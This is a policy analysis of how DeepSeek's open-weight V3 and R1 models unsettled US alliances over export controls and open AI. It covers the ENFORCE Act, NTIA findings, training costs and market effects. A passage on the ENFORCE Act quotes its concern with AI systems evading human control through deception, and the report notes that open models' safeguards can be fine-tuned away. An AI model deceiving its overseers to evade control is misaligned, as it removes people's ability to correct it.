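# How the DeepSeek releases changed alliances over open-weight AI

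## Who agreed with whom on open-weight AI before January 2025

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its trained numerical parameters, so anyone can download, run and modify it. American politicians, companies and campaigners have disagreed since at least 2023 about whether the most capable models should be released this way. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, an open-weight model nearly as capable as the best American ones, and the release unsettled the alliances that had formed over this question. Before R1, groups with different aims had backed the same policies, in some cases because they shared a belief about who could build highly capable models and who would release them openly.

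### Open weights, closed models and open source

A language model answers a question by doing arithmetic with billions of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights over a very large set of examples to improve the model's outputs, and nearly everything the model learns is stored in them. Anyone who has the weights and enough chips can therefore run the model without training it, which is the expensive part.

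The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private. Users reach the model through a website or an API (a connection that lets one program send requests to another) and see only its outputs. The developer can watch for misuse, cut off a customer or withdraw the model. The developer of a fully open-source model releases the training code and information about the data as well as the weights, and lets people use all of it for any purpose. Few well-known models meet that standard. Meta's Llama models, the leading American open-weight series in 2024, did not, because they had licence conditions and Meta did not release their training data. People in the debate often called both open-weight and fully open models "open source", which came to matter because a legal exemption depended on the exact terms of release.

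Developers cannot take back published weights, even if they later learn that a model helps people make weapons. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that advises the president on technology policy, explained why in a report for the White House, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). A distribution site can delete its copy, but people who have already downloaded the file can pass it on. The French company Mistral released one model, Mixtral 8x7B, over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls. Users can also strip out the developer's safeguards by fine-tuning an open model, which means training it a little further on new data. Because they run the model on their own machines, the developer cannot see what they do with it.

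### The camps

China hawks most wanted to deny the Chinese government a strategic advantage. In Congress, they included Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Republican and senior Democrat on the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Outside Congress, Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser from 2019 to 2021, was a prominent China hawk.

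Open-source advocates wanted developers to be able to publish weights without government permission. They included Meta, its then chief AI scientist Yann LeCun, and the venture investor Marc Andreessen. Civil-liberties groups such as the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) took the same position, though they sold no models and had little else in common with Andreessen.

Safety advocates mainly wanted to prevent catastrophic misuse of AI or loss of control over it. They included campaign groups such as Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which has since endorsed a bill against chip smuggling on national-security grounds. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, raised similar concerns while his company sold access to a closed model.

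In May 2024, when the Biden administration was considering export restrictions on closed models, a source told Axios that AI companies had reached no consensus (*Inside the AI export controls debate*, 2024). Matt Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, said one reason was that controls on closed models alone would hurt OpenAI and help Meta.

### Keeping advanced AI from China

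In March 2024, LeCun criticized the first alliance, writing that some of the people lobbying to limit open-source AI invoked military and economic security, and others "the fantasy of existential risk". He wrote this during a weekend argument on X between the investors Andreessen and Vinod Khosla, which Confino (2024) reported for Fortune in *Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, and other tech billionaires bicker*. Elon Musk had just sued OpenAI, partly for abandoning its original openness. Khosla defended the company, and Andreessen accused him of lobbying to ban open source. Khosla asked in reply whether Andreessen would open-source the Manhattan Project, and said AI was more serious for national security.

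Khosla's firm had put $50 million into OpenAI in 2019, which gave him a financial reason to oppose open weights, apart from any concern about safety or defence. That does not make his security argument insincere, as he had warned before of an economic war with China over technology. Andreessen replied by taking the comparison with the Manhattan Project literally. The project had armed guards and security vetting, while OpenAI had nothing of the kind, and Andreessen supposed that China was getting "nightly downloads" of American AI research. He then called the whole scenario absurd, on the grounds that AI is mathematics and not a bomb. He had still identified a weakness in Khosla's argument, because withholding weights from the public keeps them from Beijing only if the laboratory can also keep out spies. Khosla accepted this and agreed that the government should help protect the most advanced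 AI and require that protection.

McCaul made the same comparison in committee that May. GovAI's *Export Controls and Export Promotion* reports that in November the congressional commission that studies China's economy and military called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build human-level AI before China did.

The clearest joint statement by a safety-minded developer and a China hawk appeared in the Wall Street Journal on 6 January 2025, two weeks before R1. In *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage*, Amodei and Pottinger (2025) predicted that by 2027 AI would probably be smarter than Nobel Prize winners across most of science and engineering, and that the first countries to build such systems would gain a lasting strategic advantage. They wanted tighter US export controls on advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools sold to China. Their proposals included tracking exported hardware,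 stopping Chinese shell companies from using data centres in third countries, and keeping the largest AI data centres in the United States and its closest partners. They also asked the government to assess how AI systems themselves might threaten Americans.

They did not mention open weights. These camps agreed firmly on chips but much less on models. Chip controls deny a country the computing power it needs to train an advanced model, but a country that can download a finished American model has less training to do. NTIA acknowledged that open weights could let rivals get around the controls and reach similar performance without the same investment in hardware. Hawks who supported chip controls therefore had a reason to restrict weights too.

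### The ENFORCE Act

Four House members introduced the ENFORCE Act on 8 May 2024 to give the government that option: McCaul, Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi and Susan Wild, a Democrat. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, could already stop sales of advanced chips but had no clear legal authority over AI models. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *ENFORCE Act Bill Summary* (2024), an American company could therefore sell its most powerful system to China without applying for a licence.

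The U.S. House of Representatives' *Enhancing National Frameworks for Overseas Restriction of Critical Exports Act* (2024) expressly included model weights in its definition of an AI system. A system would count as "covered" if it performed well at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, or could foreseeably be modified to do so, regardless of any safeguards that came with it. Such tasks included lowering the barrier to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling automated cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. This definition was temporary, and the Commerce Department would have had a year to write its own. The bill would have allowed, but not required, the president to make exports of covered systems subject to a licence and to control what Americans anywhere in the world did to help build them.

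The ENFORCE Act, a bill backed by hawks, covered AI that could evade human control, which is a safety advocate's worry, because its drafters had borrowed their definition. SIIA (2024), a trade association for software and information companies, traced the definition to President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. The shared wording let people support the bill for either hawkish or safety reasons. Foundation for American Innovation's *The ENFORCE Act Secures America's AI Leadership in the Race against China* (2024) gave both, adding that the most advanced systems would soon cost billions of dollars to produce and almost nothing to move across a border.

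On 22 May the committee approved an amended version by 43 votes to 3. LegiScan's *US HB8315* (2024) lists eight Republican and four Democratic sponsors and records no action after that vote. The full House never voted on the bill, which lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

The main dispute was whether the bill covered open models. In remarks published by the House Foreign Affairs Committee, McCaul told colleagues that it would allow controls on closed systems without "affecting open-source models". Reporters at The Register found no such protection in the text. They also noted that its wording on foreseeable modification could cover many popular open models, since users routinely fine-tune them.

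Supporters of the bill called this fear unfounded in a September 2024 letter to congressional leaders, Foundation for American Innovation's *Coalition Letter* (2024). The signers, who described themselves as supporters of open-source AI, were people at that think tank, Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Institute for Progress and other groups. They argued that the Bureau does not treat publication as an export. That was true under the existing regulations, but the bill as introduced would have allowed licence requirements even for items "not subject to control" under existing law, which on a plain reading include published software.

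The bill would also have amended the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets presidents restrict trade in emergencies but protects the flow of information across borders, except for information already under certain export controls. It would have rewritten that exception to refer to the section of law containing its new AI licensing provisions. The House Foreign Affairs Committee presented the change as an update, since the old wording cited a repealed act. Reuters' *US lawmakers unveil bill to make it easier to restrict exports* reported that it would remove an obstacle to regulating exports of open-source AI. Both descriptions fit the text. McCaul's assurance is best read as a prediction of how officials would use the power, because nothing in the bill as introduced would have required them to keep to it.

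### The coalition against controls on weights

The day before the committee vote, the ACLU (2024), the Center for Democracy & Technology, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and New America's Open Technology Institute wrote to the committee's members. No company signed the letter. The four groups objected that putting a model online makes it available abroad, which counts as an export, so the Commerce Department could in effect ban online publication.

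Their reasons, which had little to do with China, were that outside researchers need access to models to test them for discrimination, that scientific progress in AI had drawn heavily on freely available work, and that a federal appeals court had held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code. The signatories acknowledged that lawyers disagree about whether the same holds for weights, which humans do not read, but the bill covered whole systems, including code. They said they knew of no evidence beyond speculation that AI appreciably increased the danger from weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

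They asked only for the bill, or a committee report, to instruct officials that the exemption for published software covers open AI. That exemption applies only to software released without restrictions on redistribution, and many developers attach conditions, such as limiting use to research. So even if the exemption had survived the ENFORCE Act, it might not have covered much of what people called open AI.

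Business groups took a similar position for different reasons. SIIA argued that licensing would make American firms less competitive and could strengthen foreign ones, and it preferred review by the new US AI Safety Institute. Meta's slogan was that open-source AI is "available to all, not just the few". This argument about concentrated power also suited Meta because its rivals sold closed models. In California, the same broad coalition fought Senate Bill 1047, a safety bill for large models, because it covered open ones. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, and Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* cites the backlash against it as one reason federal officials later did not restrict open models.

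### What the government decided

The NTIA's July 2024 report was the first full official US position on open weights. Biden had requested it in an executive order, and the public submitted 332 comments. NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions permanently. It recommended that the government collect evidence, set thresholds for particular risks, and act if a model crossed them.

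Much of this depended on what the agency called the "policymaking runway", the time between a leading closed model gaining a capability and open models matching it. Officials could use that time to study a dangerous capability in closed models. Once open models caught up, restrictions would do little because the capability would already be in circulation. The agency also noted in passing that the risks would persist "regardless of U.S. policy" if other countries able to build such models did not restrict them, a scenario that was still hypothetical in July 2024.

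Binding rules followed on 13 January 2025, a week before R1. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) introduced the diffusion rule, which limited chip exports to most of the world and created the first US export controls on model weights. The weight controls applied to closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations (individual calculations). Open-weight models were exempt. Closed models less powerful than the best open one were also exempt, even if they met that threshold, on the grounds that a licence requirement could not stop people from downloading an equally capable model elsewhere.

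*The Parting Blow*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, explained the details of the controls. Someone who built on a published model was also exempt, unless the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of the operations used to train the most advanced open model, whichever was higher. The ceiling for closed models would rise as developers published larger open ones. But the Bureau compared models by training compute, so if a developer published a very capable model trained with little compute, the ceiling would not move, and American companies would need licences to export weights no better than those anyone could download for free.

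The Bureau said it exempted open models from the rule because their benefits "currently outweigh the risks", as quoted in *The Open Weight Paradox*. The incoming administration moved to rescind the rule, and AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* now marks it as defunct.

### Three premises

These positions depended on three factual beliefs. Few people argued for them at length, because in 2024 they seemed obviously true.

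Both supporters and opponents of restrictions on open weights believed that America supplied the best open models and China borrowed them. The evidence was decent. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a leading laboratory, said in Chinese state media that most Chinese models were built on Llama, according to Reuters. Engineers had found that a model from 01.AI, one of China's best-known start-ups, was too. NTIA judged many American open models more advanced than most closed models from other countries. Hawks who wanted power to restrict open weights argued that each American release therefore helped a rival. Open-model companies and their allies argued that if the world was building on American models, restrictions would give up America's lead.

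China hawks and safety advocates both relied on the belief that chip controls kept China well behind. Hawks wanted the lag itself, while safety advocates wanted the time it gave American developers to work on dangerous systems without a close competitor. In an op-ed, Amodei and Pottinger supported this belief with a remark by the head of a leading Chinese AI firm that the chip embargo was the main obstacle, and an estimate by the head of ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, that China would lag the West by 10 to 15 years. That estimate was about manufacturing high-end chips, so it applies to AI models only if Chinese developers can neither obtain foreign chips nor manage with fewer. The op-ed itself described how they were obtaining foreign chips.

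The last premise was that an American decision to withhold weights keeps a capability out of circulation. Khosla assumed this in his question to Andreessen, as does anyone who proposes export controls on weights. Safety advocates who wanted limits on open weights depended on the premise most, because a terrorist can use a downloaded model no matter who published it. A China hawk can be content if withholding only forces China to do its own work. The premise also depended on the other two, because withholding fails once someone else can build an equal model and wants to release it.

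Civil-liberties groups relied on none of the three. Their case for auditing models and for free speech would read the same whichever country led.

Several people and groups held views that did not fit neatly with their camps. Khosla, like the safety advocates, wanted limits on openness, but he opposed slowing AI down because he considered hostile states the far greater danger. Musk attacked OpenAI for closing its work but agreed, in the same weekend's argument, that a foreign state could easily steal it. The signatories of the September letter supported open source but also backed a bill that other open-source supporters feared. When the NTIA report appeared, the Open Technology Institute's *NTIA's Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models' Importance to America's Economy* (2024) listed U.S. geopolitical interests among the benefits of open models. The institute's joint letter with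 the ACLU two months earlier did not include that argument.

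## What DeepSeek released and what it appeared to show

DeepSeek, an affiliate of a Chinese hedge fund, released V3, a general-purpose language model, on 26 December 2024. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, which it made by training the base version of V3 further to work through hard problems step by step. Much of the later confusion came from people citing V3's training cost as the cost of R1's abilities.

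### How V3 works

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model with 671 billion parameters, only 37 billion of which are active for any one token (a word or part of a word). Engineers call this design a mixture of experts, because most of the parameters belong to sub-networks called experts. Epoch AI (2025), a research group that studies trends in AI, explains that V3 sends each token to eight of 256 experts, plus one more that handles every token. Training costs depend mainly on the active parameters, so V3 costs about as much to train as a much smaller model while having the storage capacity of a huge one.

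Epoch AI estimated V3's training compute with a standard formula of six operations per active parameter per token. With 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, that gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. The diffusion rule's threshold for closed models was about thirty times as high. Yet in DeepSeek's tests, V3 performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both leading closed models. A closed model that matched V3's performance and training compute would therefore have fallen below the threshold.

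### How R1 learned to reason

A reasoning model writes out its working at length before it answers. Developers had usually taught this partly by showing models worked examples written by people. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) skipped that step in their first experiment and relied on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different responses and training strengthens whatever earns a reward.

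DeepSeek gave V3's base version problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics, coding, science and logic. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem, and a program rewarded those that reached the right result in the required format, without grading the reasoning. Each answer's score was calculated by subtracting the group's average reward from its own and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation. If four of the 16 were right and all had the correct format, each right answer would score about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then made answers with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely.

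The resulting model, R1-Zero, improved its score on AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer during training, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. But its answers were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on several thousand readable solutions and repeated the reinforcement learning. It used the model this produced to help build a set of about 800,000 examples, fine-tuned the base model on those, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

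R1 scored close to o1, OpenAI's best reasoning model available to developers at the time:

| Benchmark | What it tests | R1 (%) | o1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| MATH-500 | Competition mathematics | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software bugs | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| Aider-Polyglot | Editing code | 53.3 | 61.7 |
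| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 30.1 | 47.0 |

DeepSeek tested R1 itself but copied o1's scores from OpenAI's reports, because developers in mainland China had trouble accessing o1. Epoch AI found 11 benchmarks with scores for both models, and o1 was ahead on six. It suspected that o1 was a little better overall, since developers tend to publish results that make their own models look good. Chatbot Arena, an independent site where people vote between two anonymous answers, ranked R1 joint first with o1 and a Google model on 24 January, after correcting for writing style.

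### The licence and the price

R1 was an open-weight model with an unusually generous licence. DeepSeek published its weights under the MIT License, a software licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the licensed work. In its announcement, DeepSeek (2025) invited people to train other models on R1's outputs. DeepSeek had itself fine-tuned six smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on examples generated by R1, and it released those too. The announcement called R1 "fully open-source", but in *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI*, written at the Alan Turing Institute in London, Mercer, Spillard and Martin (2025) disagreed because DeepSeek had kept the training data private.

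Developers who did not want to run R1 themselves could pay DeepSeek $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compares these prices with the $15 and $60 that OpenAI charged for o1-preview, an early version of o1. OpenAI's prices were about 27 times as high. GPT-4o, which does not reason at length before answering, cost $2.50 and $10.

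Epoch AI thought R1's price was lower mostly because OpenAI charged a large markup while DeepSeek sold R1 at close to cost, not because R1 was more efficient, as some people had concluded. The low price was still likely to last, because any company with enough chips could download R1 and offer it to customers. Taboga notes that this competition ties the price to the cost of renting chips.

### What the $5.576 million paid for

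DeepSeek calculated its training costs by counting the hours its chips ran and multiplying by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour per chip. The chips were Nvidia H800s, which exchange data with each other more slowly than Nvidia's H100s. DeepSeek published the V3 figures in December 2024 and the R1 figures in a later revision of the R1 paper.

| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
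| V3: main training run | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: final fine-tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Fine-tuning data for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **R1 total** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |

DeepSeek's reported training figures are consistent with one another. According to the V3 report, each trillion tokens took 180,000 GPU-hours, so 14.8 trillion tokens took 2,664,000. Spread across the 2,048 chips in DeepSeek's cluster, that is about 54 days, which fits the company's statement that the run took less than two months. For R1-Zero, 512 chips running for 198 hours gives about 101,000 GPU-hours, the figure in the table.

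The inputs are harder to verify. Taboga points out that DeepSeek reported most of them itself and that later analysts doubted them. Some senators were suspicious at once. John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, said someone had suggested to him that "China may be lying", according to Bloomberg Government's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill* (2025). Epoch AI found no sign of underreporting. Anyone can read the number of parameters from the published files, and 14.8 trillion tokens is an ordinary amount of data for a model of this scale. Epoch AI calculated from those two numbers that DeepSeek's chips had achieved only about 23% of their theoretical speed, so it considered the reported hours, if anything, high for a model of this design.

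DeepSeek assumed the $2 hourly rental price rather than reporting an actual payment. At $4 an hour, V3 would have cost about $11 million, still remarkably little. The costs left out of the total would add much more than a higher rental price would. DeepSeek states that the total excludes earlier research and trial runs comparing designs, methods and data. It also excludes salaries and overheads. The R1 figure omits preparatory experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model, which DeepSeek ran on older A100 chips.

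R1 was built on V3, so the $294,000 is an addition to V3's cost, not the whole cost of R1. The two figures total $5.87 million. Before DeepSeek disclosed its R1 costs, Epoch AI had estimated the cost of training R1 from V3 at about $1 million, but warned that it had to guess how many answers the model produced at each training step.

### Why "a frontier model for $6 million" was a misreading

Six million dollars is a reasonable estimate of what the final training runs behind R1 cost. People were wrong to compare it with the hundreds of billions of dollars that, according to Bloomberg Government, American companies were spending on AI. That money paid for data centres, staff, research and the chips that serve customers. DeepSeek had such expenses too, but its total excludes them.

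It is fairer to compare final training runs. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) puts Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which performed about as well as V3 or worse, at 30.84 million GPU-hours on H100s, 11 times V3's total. The gap looks much wider in dollars. Taboga quotes Stanford's AI Index, which estimated the compute for that Llama model at $170 million, about 30 times DeepSeek's figure for V3. But at DeepSeek's rate of $2 per GPU-hour, Llama's hours would cost about $62 million, so much of the thirtyfold gap comes from different ways of pricing chip use.

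Even an elevenfold saving has to be compared with the industry trend, because training gets cheaper every year. Tim Fist, who directed emerging technology policy at the Institute for Progress, an innovation policy research group, estimated in testimony to Congress (*Written Testimony of Tim Fist*, 2025) that V3 cost about a tenth as much as equivalent American models from eight months earlier. He also estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls about fourfold each year across the industry, and concluded that V3 "wasn't too far off" the trend. That seems a little dismissive, because at his rate costs would fall by a factor of only about 2.5 in eight months, and a tenfold cut would take about 20 months. His figures therefore put DeepSeek about a year ahead of the trend, though the figures rest partly on an outside estimate of how much compute Anthropic used.

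DeepSeek may also have benefited from its competitors' spending. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the web pages in V3's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that V3 may have learned from them indirectly. They say they did not add such material on purpose. On 29 January 2025 OpenAI suggested that DeepSeek might have "inappropriately distilled" its models, but Mercer and colleagues wrote a few days later that they knew of no confirmation.

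### The market reaction

Share prices hardly changed when DeepSeek released R1. They fell a week later, after people had seen how many users it was attracting and outside analysts had studied it. From the close on Friday 24 January to the close on Monday 27 January, Nvidia fell 17.0%, losing nearly $600 billion in market value. An index of semiconductor companies fell 9.1%, the Nasdaq 100 3.0% and the S&P 500 1.5%. These figures come from Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy who compared this episode with the release of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026.

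Chip companies fell most because investors took the cost claim as a sign that demand for chips would be lower than expected. Forecasts of Nvidia's sales assumed that each new generation of models would need far more chips. If a laboratory could train a leading model on 2,048 chips, those forecasts looked too high, and so did the value of companies that supplied or financed data centres. Investors had less reason to sell shares in companies that buy chips, since cheaper training would save those companies money. Meta rose 1.9% and Amazon 0.2%, but Alphabet and Microsoft, which are also large buyers, fell 4.2% and 2.1%.

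Taboga warns against treating any of these numbers as the effect of R1. They are raw price changes from the middle of an earnings season, when company results also move share prices. Other news could have deepened or softened the fall, so R1's effect may have been smaller or larger than the measured drop. Still, a drop this concentrated in chip companies fits the explanation about demand better than a general fear of Chinese competition, which should have hurt the American model developers at least as much.

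Some analysts thought greater efficiency would increase demand for chips, not reduce it as investors feared. In *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Yasir Atalan cited Jevons' paradox, the observation that people often use more of a resource in total once they can use it more efficiently. Cheaper training would lead more companies to train and run models, and they would all need chips. The collapse that investors feared did not happen, and Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter ending April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter of 2026. Efficiency may not have caused this growth, since companies were already planning large data centres before R1.

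### Three claims and the beliefs they threatened

Politicians and investors often treated three separate claims as one: that a Chinese laboratory had nearly reached the frontier, that it had spent very little, and that anyone could download the result. Each claim rested on different evidence and did different damage to the beliefs behind the alliances of 2024.

The claim about capability was well supported, and it undercut the belief that America supplied the best open models while China borrowed them. DeepSeek had trained V3 from scratch instead of adapting Llama, and V3 did at least as well as Llama's largest version. Mercer and colleagues list several other strong Chinese models from the same weeks, including Moonshot AI's Kimi k1.5, which appeared on the same day as R1 and had a reported AIME score of 77.5%. American models still had wider reach. Fist counted about 12 million downloads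 of DeepSeek's models by April 2025 and 24 million of Meta's. Borrowing continued, now in both directions, and two of the six small models that DeepSeek released with R1 were versions of Llama.

The claim about cost challenged the belief that chip controls kept China well behind, because a laboratory that needs few chips is hurt less by a shortage. The evidence was mixed. DeepSeek's final runs were cheap, but little can be learned from its published costs about how many chips it needed for research, or what it would have built with more. Its chief executive had said in 2024 that the company's problem was bans on advanced chips and had never been money.

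The third claim was the easiest to check, since anyone could download the files. It cast doubt on the belief that an American decision to withhold weights keeps a capability out of circulation. OpenAI had never released o1's weights, yet a model of similar ability was now available to everyone, including people who wanted to remove its safeguards, a risk that Guo and colleagues acknowledge. Withholding the weights had still caused some delay, since open models took about four months to catch up after OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024. That left officials a very short "policymaking runway", NTIA's term for the time they have to study a capability before it spreads.

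### Was it a "Sputnik moment"?

Marc Andreessen called R1 a "Sputnik moment" for AI. The Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957 shocked the United States into spending heavily on science and space. President Trump called R1 a "wake-up call".

Fist told a House Science subcommittee on 8 April 2025 that the comparison with Sputnik was "technically misleading" for three reasons. Sputnik was far ahead of anything the Americans had flown, while DeepSeek's best work was comparable to American models from mid-2024, about eight months behind the leaders. DeepSeek also let anyone download its technology, which the Soviet Union had kept secret. Finally, Soviet engineers built Sputnik with Soviet technology, whereas DeepSeek used Nvidia's chips and the transformer, a basic model design from Google.

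The last two reasons are sound, but the eight-month estimate fits V3 better than R1. Fist based it on the time between the end of training for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and for V3. R1 was far better at mathematics than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It solved 79.8% of the AIME problems, while the October 2024 version of Sonnet solved 16.0%. R1 is more fairly compared with o1, and the version of o1 in DeepSeek's table was dated 17 December 2024, five weeks before R1's release. Release dates can understate a lag, because companies often finish a model some time before they release it. Epoch AI's estimate of about six months, which also relied on V3, seems reasonable for DeepSeek's work as a whole. By any of these estimates, DeepSeek had nearly caught up but was not ahead.

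The comparison works better as a description of the surprise. Fist told the subcommittee that R1 had surprised Washington even though DeepSeek's research was public and its use of American chips was known. Specialists had less reason to be surprised, because DeepSeek had published many of the ideas behind V3 during 2024 and had previewed a smaller reasoning model, R1-Lite, that November.

Atalan also rejected the label, but suspected that Beijing had coordinated the cluster of Chinese releases before the Lunar New Year. The article offers no evidence for this beyond the timing. Mercer and colleagues mention that DeepSeek may simply have wanted to finish R1 before the holiday.

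### DeepSeek's later models

DeepSeek kept publishing weights after R1. Its change log (DeepSeek, 2026) includes an update to V3 in March 2025 and one to R1 on 28 May. According to the log, the new R1 solved 87.5% of the problems on the 2025 AIME, up from 70.0%. V3.1, released on 21 August, combined the two lines in one model that could either answer directly or reason first. V3.2 followed on 1 December 2025.

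DeepSeek's next generation took longer. The company released a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026. Muller (2026) reported two versions in *China's DeepSeek launches preview of new AI model*, for the German broadcaster DW. According to TechRound, V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, with 49 billion active at a time, and the cheaper V4-Flash has 284 billion, with 13 billion active. DeepSeek fully released V4-Pro on 13 August.

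Within a month, on 10 September 2026, DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash, a smaller model with 552 billion parameters, of which 8 billion are active when it reads and 16 billion when it writes. DeepSeek (2026) reported that it performed better than V4-Pro, cost less and ran faster. The company began sending V4-Pro's traffic to it until a V4.1-Pro was ready. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts* (Franzen, 2026), a VentureBeat article, reported that the model has the same MIT licence as R1. At launch it cost $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens off-peak, and twice as much at peak times. The peak price was a little over half of what DeepSeek had charged for R1. An updated V4.1-Flash followed on 17 October.

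## How open-source advocates made openness a question of national competitiveness

Before R1, open-source advocates mostly defended open models on grounds of research, competition, outside scrutiny and free speech, which had little to do with China. After R1, many led with the argument that if the United States did not supply the open models that the rest of the world builds on, China would, and would gain influence and business by doing so.

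### The national-security case before R1

Marc Andreessen had linked openness to national security a year earlier, but for a different reason. On 30 January 2024, the economist Tyler Cowen interviewed him at an event run by his investment firm, a16z, and asked why open-source AI in particular mattered for national security. Andreessen drew on computer security in his answer, which was published that March in the transcript *Marc Andreessen on AI and Dynamism* (Conversations with Tyler, 2024). He said that a company that hides its code leaves the flaws in it, and that thieves can easily get the code anyway, for instance by having a cleaner plug a USB stick into a machine at 3 a.m. He argued that public code is safer because its developers have to make it secure even against people who have read it, and because more people look for mistakes.

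The analogy only partly holds for AI. A programmer can read source code and spot an error, but nobody can read billions of weights that way, and a publicly released model does not stay safe if users can remove its safeguards. Andreessen's reason also had nothing to do with which country led. When Cowen later turned to geopolitics, Andreessen expected the United States and China to dominate AI, rated America very highly for invention, and named France's Mistral as the leading open-source AI company, but he did not connect the rivalry with openness. Two years later he discussed why open source complicates competition between the two countries, according to a16z's *Marc Andreessen: Who Runs the World's AI?* (2026).

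Advocates linked open models to national competitiveness before R1. CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, written during the fight over California's Senate Bill 1047, listed competitiveness among the benefits that supporters claimed for open models. It added that a wide choice of such models might help the Pentagon buy and maintain AI systems competitively. During the presidential transition, The National Interest's *How Donald Trump Can Undercut China’s AI Strategy* presented open-source AI as the way to compete with China "in both cost and capability". An op-ed in The Hill urged the incoming administration to aim for "global dependencies on U.S. industry" and to pay for open development, perhaps through a sovereign wealth fund. An article in Just Security warned that limits on American open models would hand much of the world market to adversaries. When it was published,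 the worrying example was still China's use of Llama 1, an American model from early 2023.

So the argument was already in print. Its supporters lacked a Chinese open model that politicians had heard of.

### How R1 raised its standing

In mid-2024, Adam Thierer, a fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told a congressional committee that America was lucky its AI companies were firmly in the lead and did not yet have to worry about a Chinese surprise. On 8 April 2025, Thierer (2025) reminded a House subcommittee of that testimony and admitted he was stunned by how fast China had caught up. He then listed eight things America must do to beat China, starting with open-source AI and ending with free speech.

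Thierer had set out his reasoning in February, in R Street Institute's *Ramifications of China's DeepSeek Moment, Part 3*, under the heading "Open-source Supremacy Is Crucial". He wrote that Chinese systems would fill the gap if the United States restricted its own open models. Many of his other recommendations, such as overriding state AI laws and reviewing federal rules, were deregulatory measures that could largely be justified without DeepSeek, though R1 gave him a more urgent reason to recommend them.

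The argument also had supporters outside the free-market camp. Third Way, a centre-left think tank, published *Open-Source AI is a National Security Imperative* (2025) ten days after R1's release, so its staff had probably done much of the work beforehand. In *Open Source AI and the Future*, the Foundation for American Innovation, which had backed the ENFORCE Act, rejected as simplistic the idea that open source meant "giving away our technology to China". It said R1 made it harder to deny that openness was part of American competitiveness.

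Jared Dunnmon had spent years at the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology for the military. He wrote an essay for Foreign Affairs called "The Real Threat of Chinese AI". Riskgaming's *For America, is big or open best for AI models?* (2025), a podcast on which he appeared, framed the problem as whether to emphasize scale or openness. American companies had counted on having more compute, but DeepSeek's V3 had shown that a laboratory could improve a model quickly with less, so leading in compute might not be enough.

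### The argument in steps

Advocates differ in emphasis, but the full argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers build on models that they can download and modify.
2. Their tools, hardware choices and habits form around those models.
3. The country that supplies the most widely used models gains influence and revenue.
4. The United States should therefore supply them.

The most detailed version of this case comes from the ATOM Project (American Truly Open Models), a campaign that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert launched on 4 August 2025. Its page describes open models as the raw material of AI research. Scientists study and alter them and publish the results, which companies turn into products. The campaign's example is reinforcement learning with checkable answers, the method behind R1. Researchers were studying this method largely on Alibaba's Qwen models, so an American laboratory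 might make a discovery about reasoning by experimenting on a Chinese model without fully knowing how Alibaba had trained it.

### Are developers building on Chinese models?

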